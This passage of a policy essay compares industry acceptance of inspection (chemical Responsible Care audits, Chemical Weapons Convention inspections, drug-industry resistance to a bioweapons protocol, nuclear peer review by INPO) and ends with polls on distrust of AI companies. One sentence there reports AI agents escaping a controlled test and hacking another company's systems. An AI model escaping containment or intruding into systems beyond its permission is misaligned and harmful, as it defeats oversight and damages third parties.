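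Compulsory certification came much later. The association, renamed the American Chemistry Council in 2000, announced the overhaul in 2002, launched certification in 2005, and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited independent firms had to inspect a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. Gunningham had recommended outside audits in 1994, and the Canadian association had introduced external checks the same year.

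The desire for a better reputation led US companies to adopt a binding code less than four years after Bhopal, but it took almost 17 more years to bring about compulsory outside certification.

Antitrust law cannot be the whole reason for the delay, because it was still in force when the association required audits. Barnett and King suggest another cause, that an association wants to keep as many members as it can and strict enforcement may drive some away. Their share-price figures suggest a third cause. If accidents at one company had stopped hurting the others by the 1990s, the industry already had much of the protection it wanted and had less reason to pay for audits. This is an inference from their results, and no executive is on record as reasoning this way.

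Vidovic and colleagues report that by 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. A company could therefore satisfy much of the code by obeying the law. Outside support for the programme was fading, and some members had begun to distance themselves from it. Studies that found no environmental benefit had embarrassed the association and, according to Barnett and King, contributed to a change in the programme's leadership. The attacks of September 2001 had also made chemical plant security a national concern. Reputation was still a motive, since the association said it wanted to increase public confidence. But the original code had lost much of its value as a sign of good conduct, and the industry needed a more convincing one.

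### Whether certification improved results

Two studies tested the new audits by comparing members with non-members before and after 2005:

effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at other plants.

This method removes fixed differences between the groups, such as members' higher emissions, and any trend that affected both. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) applied it to emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) applied it to the probability and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect.

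Both studies could have missed a modest benefit. Serious accidents are rare, so chance can easily hide a small improvement. Some members may also have raised their standards before 2005, either for the voluntary reviews or because they knew audits were coming. That would make the change after 2005 look smaller than the real effect of outside checking.

A simpler explanation is that the audits do not require emissions to be below any set level. An auditor certifies that a company has a system for setting goals and working towards them, so a company can pass with modest goals. But the association based its audits on ISO 14001, and Prakash and Potoski found that companies certified to that international standard pollute less on average. Vidovic and colleagues note in their 2013 draft that researchers disagree about that standard too, and that one study found no link between certification and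 lower emissions.

The industry still cites certification as evidence of good conduct. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and improvements by members since 2017, including a 6 percent cut in hazardous air pollutants and a 39 percent cut in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions. It gives no figures for companies outside the programme, so a reader cannot tell how much members would have improved anyway. The industry's figures had the same problem in the 1990s.

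## Why did chemical companies support inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

In 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) asked governments to open more chemical plants to weapons inspectors than the treaty's negotiators had planned, even though its own safety programme did not require outside audits until 2005. The association began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978, six years before the Bhopal leak, so the leak did not prompt its initial support.

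### From making weapons to supporting a ban

Part of the American chemical industry made chemical weapons during the First World War. The industry then lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement that bans the use of such weapons in war, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

The Office of Technology Assessment traces the industry's change of attitude to the Vietnam War. US forces used napalm, an incendiary jelly, and Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin. The public outcry convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image. Students held hundreds of demonstrations in 1966 and 1967 when recruiters from Dow, which made napalm, visited campuses. Mainstream companies have since tried to avoid any association with chemical warfare.

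In 1978 the trade association, which took the name CMA a year later, began supporting negotiations for a global ban. The congressional office gives three reasons. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they would lose no business under a ban. The association wanted to help shape the treaty rather than receive a finished text it disliked. It also expected that supporting a ban would bring good publicity and that opposing one would seriously damage the industry's image.

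The companies had no weapons business to lose, which made support easy, but they could just as easily have kept quiet. The wish to shape the rules explains why the association took part in the talks, though an industry that hated the treaty might also have taken part to weaken it. Concern about publicity best explains why the association openly supported the ban. The study's advisory panel included Will Carpenter, who led the CMA's work on the treaty, and a CMA lawyer reviewed the text. Both had a chance to object to the study's unflattering account of the industry's motives, which makes that account more credible.

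### Helping to write the rules

The CMA's board formally committed the association to work for the treaty in October 1987. A working group of senior executives from ten large companies met regularly with US officials. Company representatives also travelled often to Geneva, where about 40 countries were negotiating, and advised both the American and foreign delegations.

In September 1989 Australia hosted the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons in Canberra. About 400 delegates attended, including representatives of roughly 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Hawke (1989), then Australia's prime minister, said 65 governments took part. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe jointly promised to work with governments for a global ban.

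The Los Angeles Times article *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the major producers had previously disagreed about inspections. It also reported that governments considered the industry's help vital because private companies' sales had contributed to the spread of chemical weapons. Some European companies had links to Libya's recent attempts to make them. The industry therefore had a more recent reason than Agent Orange to worry about its association with weapons, and this reason was unrelated to plant safety.

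A joint promise is easy to make, but the conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and gave negotiators practical advice on inspections. Companies also tried out the procedures in their own plants. In 1986, Australia had told the negotiators about a trial inspection of its chemical industry. By May 1992, CMA members had hosted five trial inspections, most of them at commercial plants, according to a letter in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). The number had reached seven by 1997.

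The industry made its most far-reaching proposal in June 1991. The draft treaty would have concentrated inspections on plants that made "dual-use" chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed that every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients be open to random inspection. The US government favoured the proposal at first, but then worried that it would expose sensitive military sites that produced or stored the listed chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules, to protect their young chemical industries. The negotiators widened the rules considerably, though less than the industry had asked.

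This proposal was in the companies' commercial interest because it would spread the burden to competitors in other countries and leave any single plant with a low chance of inspection. It also shows that the industry did not want only to keep inspectors out. In the invented example of five firms, each firm gained more from a rule that also bound its foreign rivals. Wider coverage would also discourage governments from hiding weapons production in ordinary chemical plants, a practice that could have brought the whole industry under suspicion.

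### Protections for trade secrets

The companies' support depended on procedures that would protect their legitimate business interests. In January 1989, though, Carpenter told a scientific meeting that many CMA members had accepted that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". The association had changed its view by April 1997, when its president, Frederick Webber, said in the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that the final text gave companies the protection they needed.

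Some of that protection came from applying different rules to chemicals according to their danger. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules and has a category for large producers of other organic chemicals. The table gives the limits described by the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Category | Example | Exports to countries outside the treaty | Limit on routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
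| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned | Set for each facility |
| Schedule 2: possible weapons and close ingredients with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in ballpoint ink and one step from mustard agent | Allowed with a certificate of peaceful use for three years, then banned | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with large commercial markets | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used in industry | Allowed with a certificate; tighter limits possible after five years | Two a year per site, plus a national limit |
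| Other organic chemicals made in large quantities | Many ordinary industrial products | No restriction | Two a year per site, plus the same national limit |

The national limit covers the last two categories together. For a country with N declared sites, it is

maximum inspections per year = the smaller of 20 and (3 + 5% of N).

In 1997, Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, said about 1,900 American sites fell into these categories. The second term would allow 98 inspections, so the limit of 20 would apply, and the average site would have about a 1 percent chance of being inspected each year. Inspections in the last category would not begin for three years.

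The reporting rules also protected secrets. William Reinsch, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, expected about 2,000 American sites to file declarations, with more than 90 percent needing only a short form. Companies had to give a site's location and general range of production on the form, but not which chemicals it made. The burden had looked much greater in 1993, when the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that at least 10,000 American plants made enough organic chemicals to have reporting duties. Later exemptions, including those for plastics makers, probably account for some of the difference.

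During an inspection, government escorts could negotiate what the inspectors were allowed to see, a practice called "managed access". Reinsch told the manager of a small chemical company that an agreement for his plant could keep inspectors away from particular areas and procedures. The US government could reject individual inspectors in advance, and would need a warrant if a company refused entry. Webber added that inspectors would be personally liable for wrongly disclosing what they learned.

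Kathleen Bailey, a former US arms control official who worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubted these measures were enough. She described government tests in which investigators collected soil and water outside the buildings of two chemical plants. At one plant, they could still detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of how the company made it. She also said traces of a sample remained in the testing equipment even after thorough cleaning, so an inspector might carry them away. Reinsch answered that American escorts had procedures for controlling the equipment, but Bailey replied that an inspector could take samples secretly.

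The Senate later required the president to certify that no samples would leave the United States. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, call this a damaging precedent because China, Russia and Iran would probably make the same demand, which would handicap the inspectors. They also call the requirement unnecessary, since the treaty already controlled how inspectors collected and analysed samples.

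### The case for public image

Winzoski, in *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, studied how scientists and companies influenced US policy on chemical and biological weapons over forty years. She argues that the chemical industry changed its position largely to repair a public image damaged by Agent Orange and other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. In her view, an industry will support a regulation that seems costly if the regulation restores its reputation and raises its profits in the long run. She draws on studies of American regulation, including one that covers the drug industry after 1937, when an untested medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed at least 107 people.

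Agent Orange was still costing its manufacturers money years after the Vietnam War. Seven of them settled a lawsuit by veterans in 1984, and Monsanto, where Carpenter was a vice president, had to pay 46 percent of the settlement, about $83 million.

Other companies with a scandal in their past also supported the treaty. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists companies whose senior executives were in favour. The list includes Monsanto, Dow and Uniroyal, which had all made Agent Orange. The head of Hercules, another maker of Agent Orange, signed a letter of support from the CMA's board. Union Carbide is also on the list, and so is Occidental, whose subsidiary had buried the waste at Love Canal.

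This pattern fits Winzoski's argument, because these companies had the most to gain from a better image. But they were also large enough to handle the paperwork, which may be why they supported the treaty. The list also includes the toy maker Hasbro, so not every company on it had been through a chemical scandal.

Better evidence comes from 1990, when American chemical producers, including Occidental, refused to sell the US Army thionyl chloride, an industrial chemical it needed for binary weapons. A binary weapon keeps two less toxic chemicals apart, then mixes them into a lethal agent shortly before use or during flight. The government tried to make Occidental supply the chemical but had backed down by early April. In May, the United States offered to stop producing binary weapons.

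The companies gave up a sale and risked a quarrel with their own government. They did not need to do this to influence the treaty's inspection rules, and the treaty's limits on trade did not yet exist. Concern for their reputation explains their refusal better, especially as the industry had promised in Canberra only about six months earlier to work for a ban. A company that then helped the Army make nerve gas would have looked hypocritical. Executives may also have believed that making such weapons was wrong, which would have led them to refuse too. Webber told the Senate that the industry supported the treaty because it was "the right thing to do", but a lobbyist would say so whatever the industry's motive.

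### The trade at risk in 1997

By the time of Webber's testimony, the industry also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. Negotiators had included the treaty's export limits to put pressure on countries that refused to join, and those limits would apply to trade with American companies if the United States stayed out.

In the autumn of 1996, it became a real possibility that the treaty would take effect without the United States. The White House withdrew it from the Senate in September because it did not have the votes. According to Krepon and colleagues, some Republican staff had become so hostile by late August that they refused to meet the chemical industry's lobbyists. On 31 October, Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, which meant that the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. The Senate approved it five days before that deadline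 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds.

The CMA's estimates of what its members could lose were inconsistent. In 1996 the association warned that they could lose $600 million a year in exports. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reported that a CMA executive repeated this figure at a lunch for business leaders on 6 March 1997. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, said that four days later the association lowered its upper estimate of lost sales to $227 million. At the April hearing, Webber said the right figure was $500 million to $600 million, but for imports and exports combined.

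Helms also questioned how much of this trade the treaty could save. He said much of the total came from one pesticide, Amiton, which American companies sold mostly to countries that had not ratified. If he was right, joining could end those sales, because Amiton is in Schedule 2 and members may not export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members after the first three years. Webber did not have figures for Amiton, but replied that all of the industry's major trading partners had signed the treaty.

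The American industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year, so a loss of $600 million would have been only about 1 percent of its exports. Avoiding that loss was still a good reason to support ratification, because inspections would cost much less. Reinsch expected inspectors to visit about 40 American commercial sites a year. Sterling Chemicals, which objected to the treaty, estimated that preparing for and completing an inspection would cost it $200,000 to $300,000. At the higher figure, 40 inspections would cost $12 million. If companies made a 10 percent profit on their exports, an invented but plausible margin, losing $227 million of sales would cost them almost $23 million. Halving the lost sales to allow for Helms's objection reduces that to about $11 million, slightly less than the cost of inspections. Neither calculation includes the cost of leaked secrets or paperwork.

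Trade can therefore help explain why the CMA campaigned so hard in 1997, but not why the association had supported a ban since 1978, when there was no treaty from which American companies could be excluded.

Some of the treaty's opponents suggested that the industry supported it in the hope of selling dangerous chemicals to hostile governments. Webber told the committee that this suggestion outraged him. The Office of Technology Assessment had said in 1993 that the treaty might eventually lead the United States to relax its controls on exports to other member countries, which would give the industry "a strong incentive" to support it. But Reinsch told the committee that the United States would keep its controls on countries such as Iran and Libya even if they joined the treaty, and Webber pointed to the industry's long record of supporting export controls.

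### The companies that objected

The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that chemical producers would not openly oppose ratification because the public strongly favoured a ban. A poll of 1,000 adults in early 1997 found 84 percent in favour of the treaty. That April, three companies still raised objections to the inspectors with the Senate committee. All three first said that they wanted to eliminate chemical weapons or stop their production, and only one, the oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, asked senators to reject the treaty in its current form. Public opinion may have made it hard for a company to oppose the ban itself.

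Dixie Chemical, a CMA member in Houston, made the most detailed objection. Ralph Johnson, its vice president for environmental affairs, said that the paperwork would be manageable but that the company would probably lose its secrets. An inspector watching a reactor could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients. Dixie made specialty chemicals in small batches, using methods it had developed itself and did not license.

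Johnson contrasted his company, Dixie, with large producers of basic chemicals such as ethylene, which can buy or license much of their technology and compete on the size and location of their plants and the cost of raw materials. An inspector who learned how such a plant worked would probably do the company little harm. This matters for the signalling argument because an inspection could harm Dixie much more than a large competitor, even though neither company made weapons. Dixie also had less to gain, because the public mainly notices large companies, a point Nash made about industry codes.

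Sterling Chemicals' president complained to the committee about confidentiality, cost and a shortage of staff, but another of the company's leaders signed the CMA board's letter endorsing the treaty. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock estimated that compliance would cost up to $500,000 a year at its three American refineries, but oil refineries were exempt, and the company admitted that it did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

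Former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave a more cynical explanation for the industry's support. He told the committee that large companies cope easily with regulation and that this keeps smaller competitors out of the market. Large companies might therefore have supported the treaty because it would burden their rivals more, though the short form later removed much of the paperwork.

Trade associations with many small members also supported the treaty. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small businesses, supported ratification, according to the White House fact sheet *Industry, business support CWC* (1997). About a third of the CMA's members had annual sales of less than $100 million. The objections at the hearing came mostly from companies that feared for their secrets or expected high costs, but these associations' support suggests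 that many small producers thought the protections adequate.

### What Bhopal had to do with it

The leak at Bhopal was a safety accident at a plant that made a legal product. Treaty inspectors check a company's declarations and look for banned chemicals, but they do not certify that its tanks are sound or that its workers are well trained. If the treaty had been in force in 1984, inspectors could have visited Bhopal the day before the leak and found no sign of weapons.

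Bhopal could therefore influence the industry's position on the treaty only by damaging its general reputation. The timing suggests it may have. The CMA surveyed its members' worries about public opinion in mid-1987. Its board adopted its policy on the treaty that October and approved Responsible Care 11 months later.

But Iraq's large-scale use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran, which ended in 1988, also increased political support for a ban. As a treaty became more likely, companies had more reason to influence its rules, whether or not they worried about their image. The Office of Technology Assessment's account of the industry's change of attitude discusses Vietnam but does not mention Bhopal. At most, Bhopal strengthened a policy that the association already had.

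The difference between checking for weapons and checking for safety also helps explain why the CMA accepted international inspectors before it required safety audits. The American industry had already left the chemical weapons business by 1978, and the inspectors were checking that companies had stayed out of it. A company that has never made nerve gas can pass a weapons inspection without changing how it runs its plant. It has to spend staff time on the visit and protect its secrets, but it need not fear an accurate report. A safety audit can reveal faults even at a company that thinks it is careful, and fixing them may require expensive new equipment.

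## Why did drug companies resist weapons inspection while nuclear plants accepted peer inspection?

American drug companies were not making biological weapons and, like the chemical companies, could expect to pass an honest weapons inspection, but their trade associations still opposed routine visits. Nuclear operators had more to fear from an accurate report because one of their reactors had just had a serious accident, yet they set up their own inspectorate later that year. Both industries worried about their reputations, but only the nuclear operators decided that inspection would help.

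### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union and Iraq both hid weapons programmes behind legitimate commercial work. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol to the treaty that would send inspectors to relevant sites.

By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Toth, had written a compromise draft. Each country would declare certain sites every year, including biodefence facilities, high-containment laboratories and some production plants. Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to randomly selected declared sites and "clarification visits" to settle questions about a declaration. Neither kind of visit would require an accusation. If a country alleged a violation, member states would vote on whether to send a challenge investigation.

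The main drug and biotechnology associations had supported ratification of the CWC, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet that the Federation of American Scientists republished. The treaty placed little burden on them, because the White House expected routine inspections to fall mainly on about 140 companies, many of which belonged to the chemical industry's own association. Under a biological protocol, however, drug and biotechnology plants would be obvious places to visit.

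### Secrets and suspicion

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out the position of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug companies' association. Members of a PhRMA committee wrote it with arms control specialists from the Federation of American Scientists. PhRMA accepted annual declarations and challenge investigations, but opposed all other visits because it thought the risk to trade secrets and facilities' reputations outweighed their value. The Federation thought the protocol could not work without those visits.

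Drug companies had unusually valuable secrets to lose. According to a 1999 US bill cited in a note published with the paper, a single bacterial strain can represent much of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Even ordinary facts about a plant could help a competitor. Its total capacity indicates how large a market the company expects, and the layout of its equipment may show how the company keeps costs down.

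Drug companies objected to inspections partly because a visit could damage their reputation. In a letter of 24 July, probably in 1998, the presidents of PhRMA and two other industry associations urged the US government to withdraw a proposal for clarification visits. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld Today that the industry expected a visited company to get the same bad press as one accused of making weapons. Industry officials also considered routine visits useless because a violator with advance notice could flush the equipment with bleach.

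This fear of bad press is a more convincing reason to resist clarification visits than random ones. A clarification visit happens because a country doubts a declaration, so it can look like an accusation, while a random visit implies nothing about the plant. But a company could still attract suspicion by protecting its secrets during a random visit, because a company hiding anthrax might refuse the same access as one hiding a fermentation method. Toth's draft let the site decide what visitors could see on transparency visits, and it banned sampling outside challenge investigations.

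Drug companies also had less reputation to gain from inspection than chemical companies did because, as Nash observed, the public thought fairly well of their industry. In terms of the signalling argument, even a careful drug company would have taken on a heavy burden for the small benefit of being thought careful.

Experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) suggested that inspectors could keep secrets. Susan Koch, a Defense Department official, told a House Committee on Government Reform hearing (*The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001) that her department knew of no sensitive information lost in 270 inspections, visits and periods of monitoring at its facilities. But more than half of these were periods of monitoring at plants that destroy old chemical weapons, and those plants had few commercial secrets comparable to a drug company's. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group,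 declined to testify at that hearing, whereas the president of the chemical industry's trade group had defended the CWC in person before the Senate.

According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), PhRMA held that a company could invite inspectors to familiarise themselves with a plant, but that such a visit would not count as monitoring compliance with the treaty. Drug companies could therefore favour visits by invitation while opposing a treaty that made visits routine.

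### The missing American trials

Trial inspections had given chemical companies evidence to use in negotiations. Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit for the biological protocol in 1996, and Britain reported on a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility in 1998. But the US government held no official practice visits at American drug companies. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, explained in the hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002) that the government could not have shared the lessons of a practice visit without giving competitors information about the company that hosted it.

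A 1999 US law required trial inspections at companies, government sites and universities, but CSIS reports that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration carried them out. Without these trials, both the supporters of inspection and the companies that feared for their secrets were unable to test their claims in an American plant.

Some people in the industry thought inspection could work. CSIS brought together scientists and managers, most with long careers in drug and biotechnology companies, who designed a five-day trial inspection. Inspectors would tour the plant, read documents, interview staff and look for inconsistencies, while the company could black out confidential details unrelated to weapons. Will Carpenter, a participant who had led the chemical association's work on the CWC, guessed that a chemical treaty would be 10 to 100 times as hard to monitor as a nuclear one, and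 a biological treaty 100 to 1,000 times as hard.

These experts spoke for themselves, not for their employers, but their plan still had to address companies' fear of publicity. A company could host a trial inspection anonymously because companies were extremely sensitive about any association with the words "biological weapons", even in the phrase "biological weapons ban". The public already associated chemical companies with weapons, so supporting a ban could improve their image. For a drug company with no such history, hosting even a trial inspection could create that association.

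### The US government's own objections

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) lists the risk to business secrets among the reasons, but deals mostly with other problems.

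The most basic problem was that inspectors might not find anything. Two weeks earlier, Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had told a House subcommittee that three administrations had doubted that any protocol could make the convention verifiable. A useful chemical arsenal requires many tons of agent, but a comparable biological one requires only pounds, and the equipment fits in a small space. Since the same equipment can make medicines, inspectors would also have to judge what its owner intended.

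Mahley added that the CWC was a poor model. Only a limited number of recognisable plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, so a country immediately raises suspicion if it fails to declare one. In biology, the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. Countries could declare only some of their sites, and inspectors could visit only some of those.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives 10 random visits a year. The average chance of a visit across all relevant sites is

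(500 ÷ 10,000) × (10 ÷ 500) = 0.1%.

The chance of inspection is 2 percent at a declared site and zero at an undeclared one, so a violator would use an undeclared site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the average American site also had only about a 1 percent chance of a routine inspection each year, but it was harder to hide a chemical plant by leaving it off the list of declared sites.

James Leonard, a former US ambassador who had helped negotiate the 1972 convention, thought the protocol would still deter violators because they could not be sure that a clean-up would remove every trace or that no employee would defect. The Arms Control Association cited a similar argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence. He argued that a weapons programme would ideally use a commercial plant as cover, but visits would force it into secret sites, where it would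 have more trouble buying equipment and operating unnoticed. Visits could make cheating harder even if inspectors never caught anyone.

The US government also had its own interests to protect. Mahley said that separate declarations could together reveal which germs American biodefence was preparing for, and so which ones it was not. Some countries also wanted to use the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment. The government would have had these objections even if every drug company had welcomed inspectors.

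Mahley told the subcommittee that exempting drug companies would probably make little difference, although he opposed an exemption. In July he said that no change to the draft would make it achieve its aims. The United States would therefore probably have rejected the draft even without the drug industry's opposition. The industry had more influence on the rules in the draft, because officials consulted drug companies throughout the talks and adopted some of their suggestions. If drug companies had supported the draft, they might have put pressure on senior officials, who in Mahley's view had left the issue to junior staff under the previous administration.

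### The inspectorate that nuclear operators built

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted. A presidential commission investigated, and in December the industry responded to its recommendations by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry funds INPO, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, though membership is voluntary.

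INPO sets performance objectives for nuclear plants, monitors their data and sends teams to evaluate them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, describes this as self-regulation by peer review, in which the operators helped write the criteria, committed to meeting them and gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), NRC chair Ho Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

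Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains how INPO uses these evaluations to put pressure on utilities. The title refers to the danger that an accident at one plant poses to all operators. INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and the utilities' chief executives see the ratings of one another's plants at an annual meeting. An executive with a poor rating has to face peers who know what it means and whose companies could suffer if his plant fails. The public does not see the ratings, so a company can admit a weakness to INPO without making it public.

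The operators also have a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a blogger highly critical of the federal regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were insuring one another, and claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho says, more cautiously, that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. On either account, poor practice can cost a company money before an accident happens.

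INPO has the backing of a regulator that can close a plant. Rees's example is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting it to change enough. Its criticism was much more effective after the shutdown, when INPO took it to the owner's board and the company's top executives left.

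The regulator and INPO have come to work closely together. The regulator has handed INPO some of its oversight of training for plant staff, and the two jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026) for an international nuclear safety convention. This closeness weakens public accountability if the regulator relies on evaluations that the public cannot read. In 1990 two members of Congress asked for a review of the relationship, and GAO (1991), Congress's audit office, recorded the members' view that the evaluations could be useful to the regulator if it used them properly.

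### Results without a comparison group

US nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since 1979. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Operators therefore keep much of the benefit of better practice themselves, as chemical companies did when Responsible Care helped them avoid accidents.

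INPO's share of the improvement is hard to measure. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it, but every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group. The regulator also changed its methods, and operators gained decades of experience. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits several causes, including the utilities' safety culture, the regulator and INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit.

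### Five differences between the industries

The table compares the chemical industry's position on the CWC with the other two cases.

| | Chemicals and the CWC | Drugs and the biological protocol | Nuclear plants and INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent shared scandal | Bhopal, and links between some companies and foreign weapons programmes | No comparable weapons scandal | Three Mile Island, months earlier |
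| Value of secrets exposed | Low for many basic chemicals, high for some specialty products | High | Low, because utilities rarely competed on how they ran reactors |
| Penalty for staying out | Limits on trade if the United States did not join | None certain | Insurance trouble and pressure from other operators |
| Regulator ready to step in | Governments already negotiating compulsory inspection | A strong drug regulator, but not for weapons | A safety regulator that could close plants |
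| Publication of findings | Final report goes to the host government | Visits might attract publicity whatever they found | Ratings stay within the industry |

The chemical and nuclear industries each accepted inspection after a scandal that affected the whole industry, as the reputational explanation predicts. But they also had less valuable secrets at risk, for the most part, and faced a penalty for staying out. Because there are only three cases, and the five differences between them tend to occur together, nobody can work out how much each difference contributed.

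A trade penalty for countries outside the protocol might have changed the drug industry's calculation. Toth's draft would have had the protocol's first review conference consider banning exports of biological materials to those countries, but the United States objected to that clause. Definite trade limits had given chemical companies a reason to campaign for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while drug companies faced only a possible ban, years away, under a protocol their government might never join.

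Drug companies have valuable secrets, yet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects their plants, and a company that refuses may be unable to sell its medicines. The CSIS group counted at least 16 similarities between its proposed trial and an FDA inspection, and judged the trial less burdensome in most of the ways the two differed. But FDA inspectors work for the companies' own government, while the protocol's inspectors would have come from an international body.

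A strong regulator can also give companies an argument against further inspection. *Alan Pearson Blogs Live from the 2008 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting* (Pearson, 2008) reports that speakers from two drug companies described their industry as already highly regulated. The nuclear regulator threatened operators over plant safety, the same subject INPO inspected. The FDA was not threatening to inspect drug companies for weapons if they refused the protocol, so its strength gave them no reason to accept it.

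Confidential findings make inspection easier to accept, but they don't protect a company if the visit itself looks like an accusation. INPO routinely visits every plant, so a visit doesn't suggest that the plant did anything wrong. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, so the public can't use them to tell good operators from bad ones. Nuclear operators accepted this arrangement because they wanted to prevent an accident that would hurt them all, and for that they didn't need the public to know which of them was best.

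Companies that worry about their reputation don't always accept inspection, since PhRMA cited reputation as a reason to refuse. These cases can't show that a scandal, a penalty or a regulator would have changed the drug companies' minds. The two industries also faced different kinds of inspection. The drug industry was considering visits by an international body, while nuclear operators were designing an inspectorate that they would fund and govern.

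A comparison within the nuclear industry avoids some of these problems, because its newcomers would suffer from an accident elsewhere just as established operators would. Camacho reports that, in April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the regulator would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, so some of the hesitation may be temporary. But most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and a company with no reactor to insure or keep running has less reason to join, even though it shares the industry's reputation.

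## Does public distrust cost frontier AI companies anything?

The chemical companies that adopted Responsible Care feared that a bad reputation would lose them permits or recruits, or lead to new laws. AI companies are unpopular too, but that gives them a reason to accept verification only if people act on their distrust and it concerns something an inspector could check.

### What people told pollsters

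In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 percent of 1,277 American adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same online poll, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Asked which mattered more, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

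OpenAI had revealed that summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Yet the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the change could be due to chance.

Much of the distrust predates the incidents of 2026. In November 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted the companies developing AI to give safety enough priority. About 70 percent apparently distrusted the companies and 12 percent trusted them, according to the group's *National AI Toplines* (2025).

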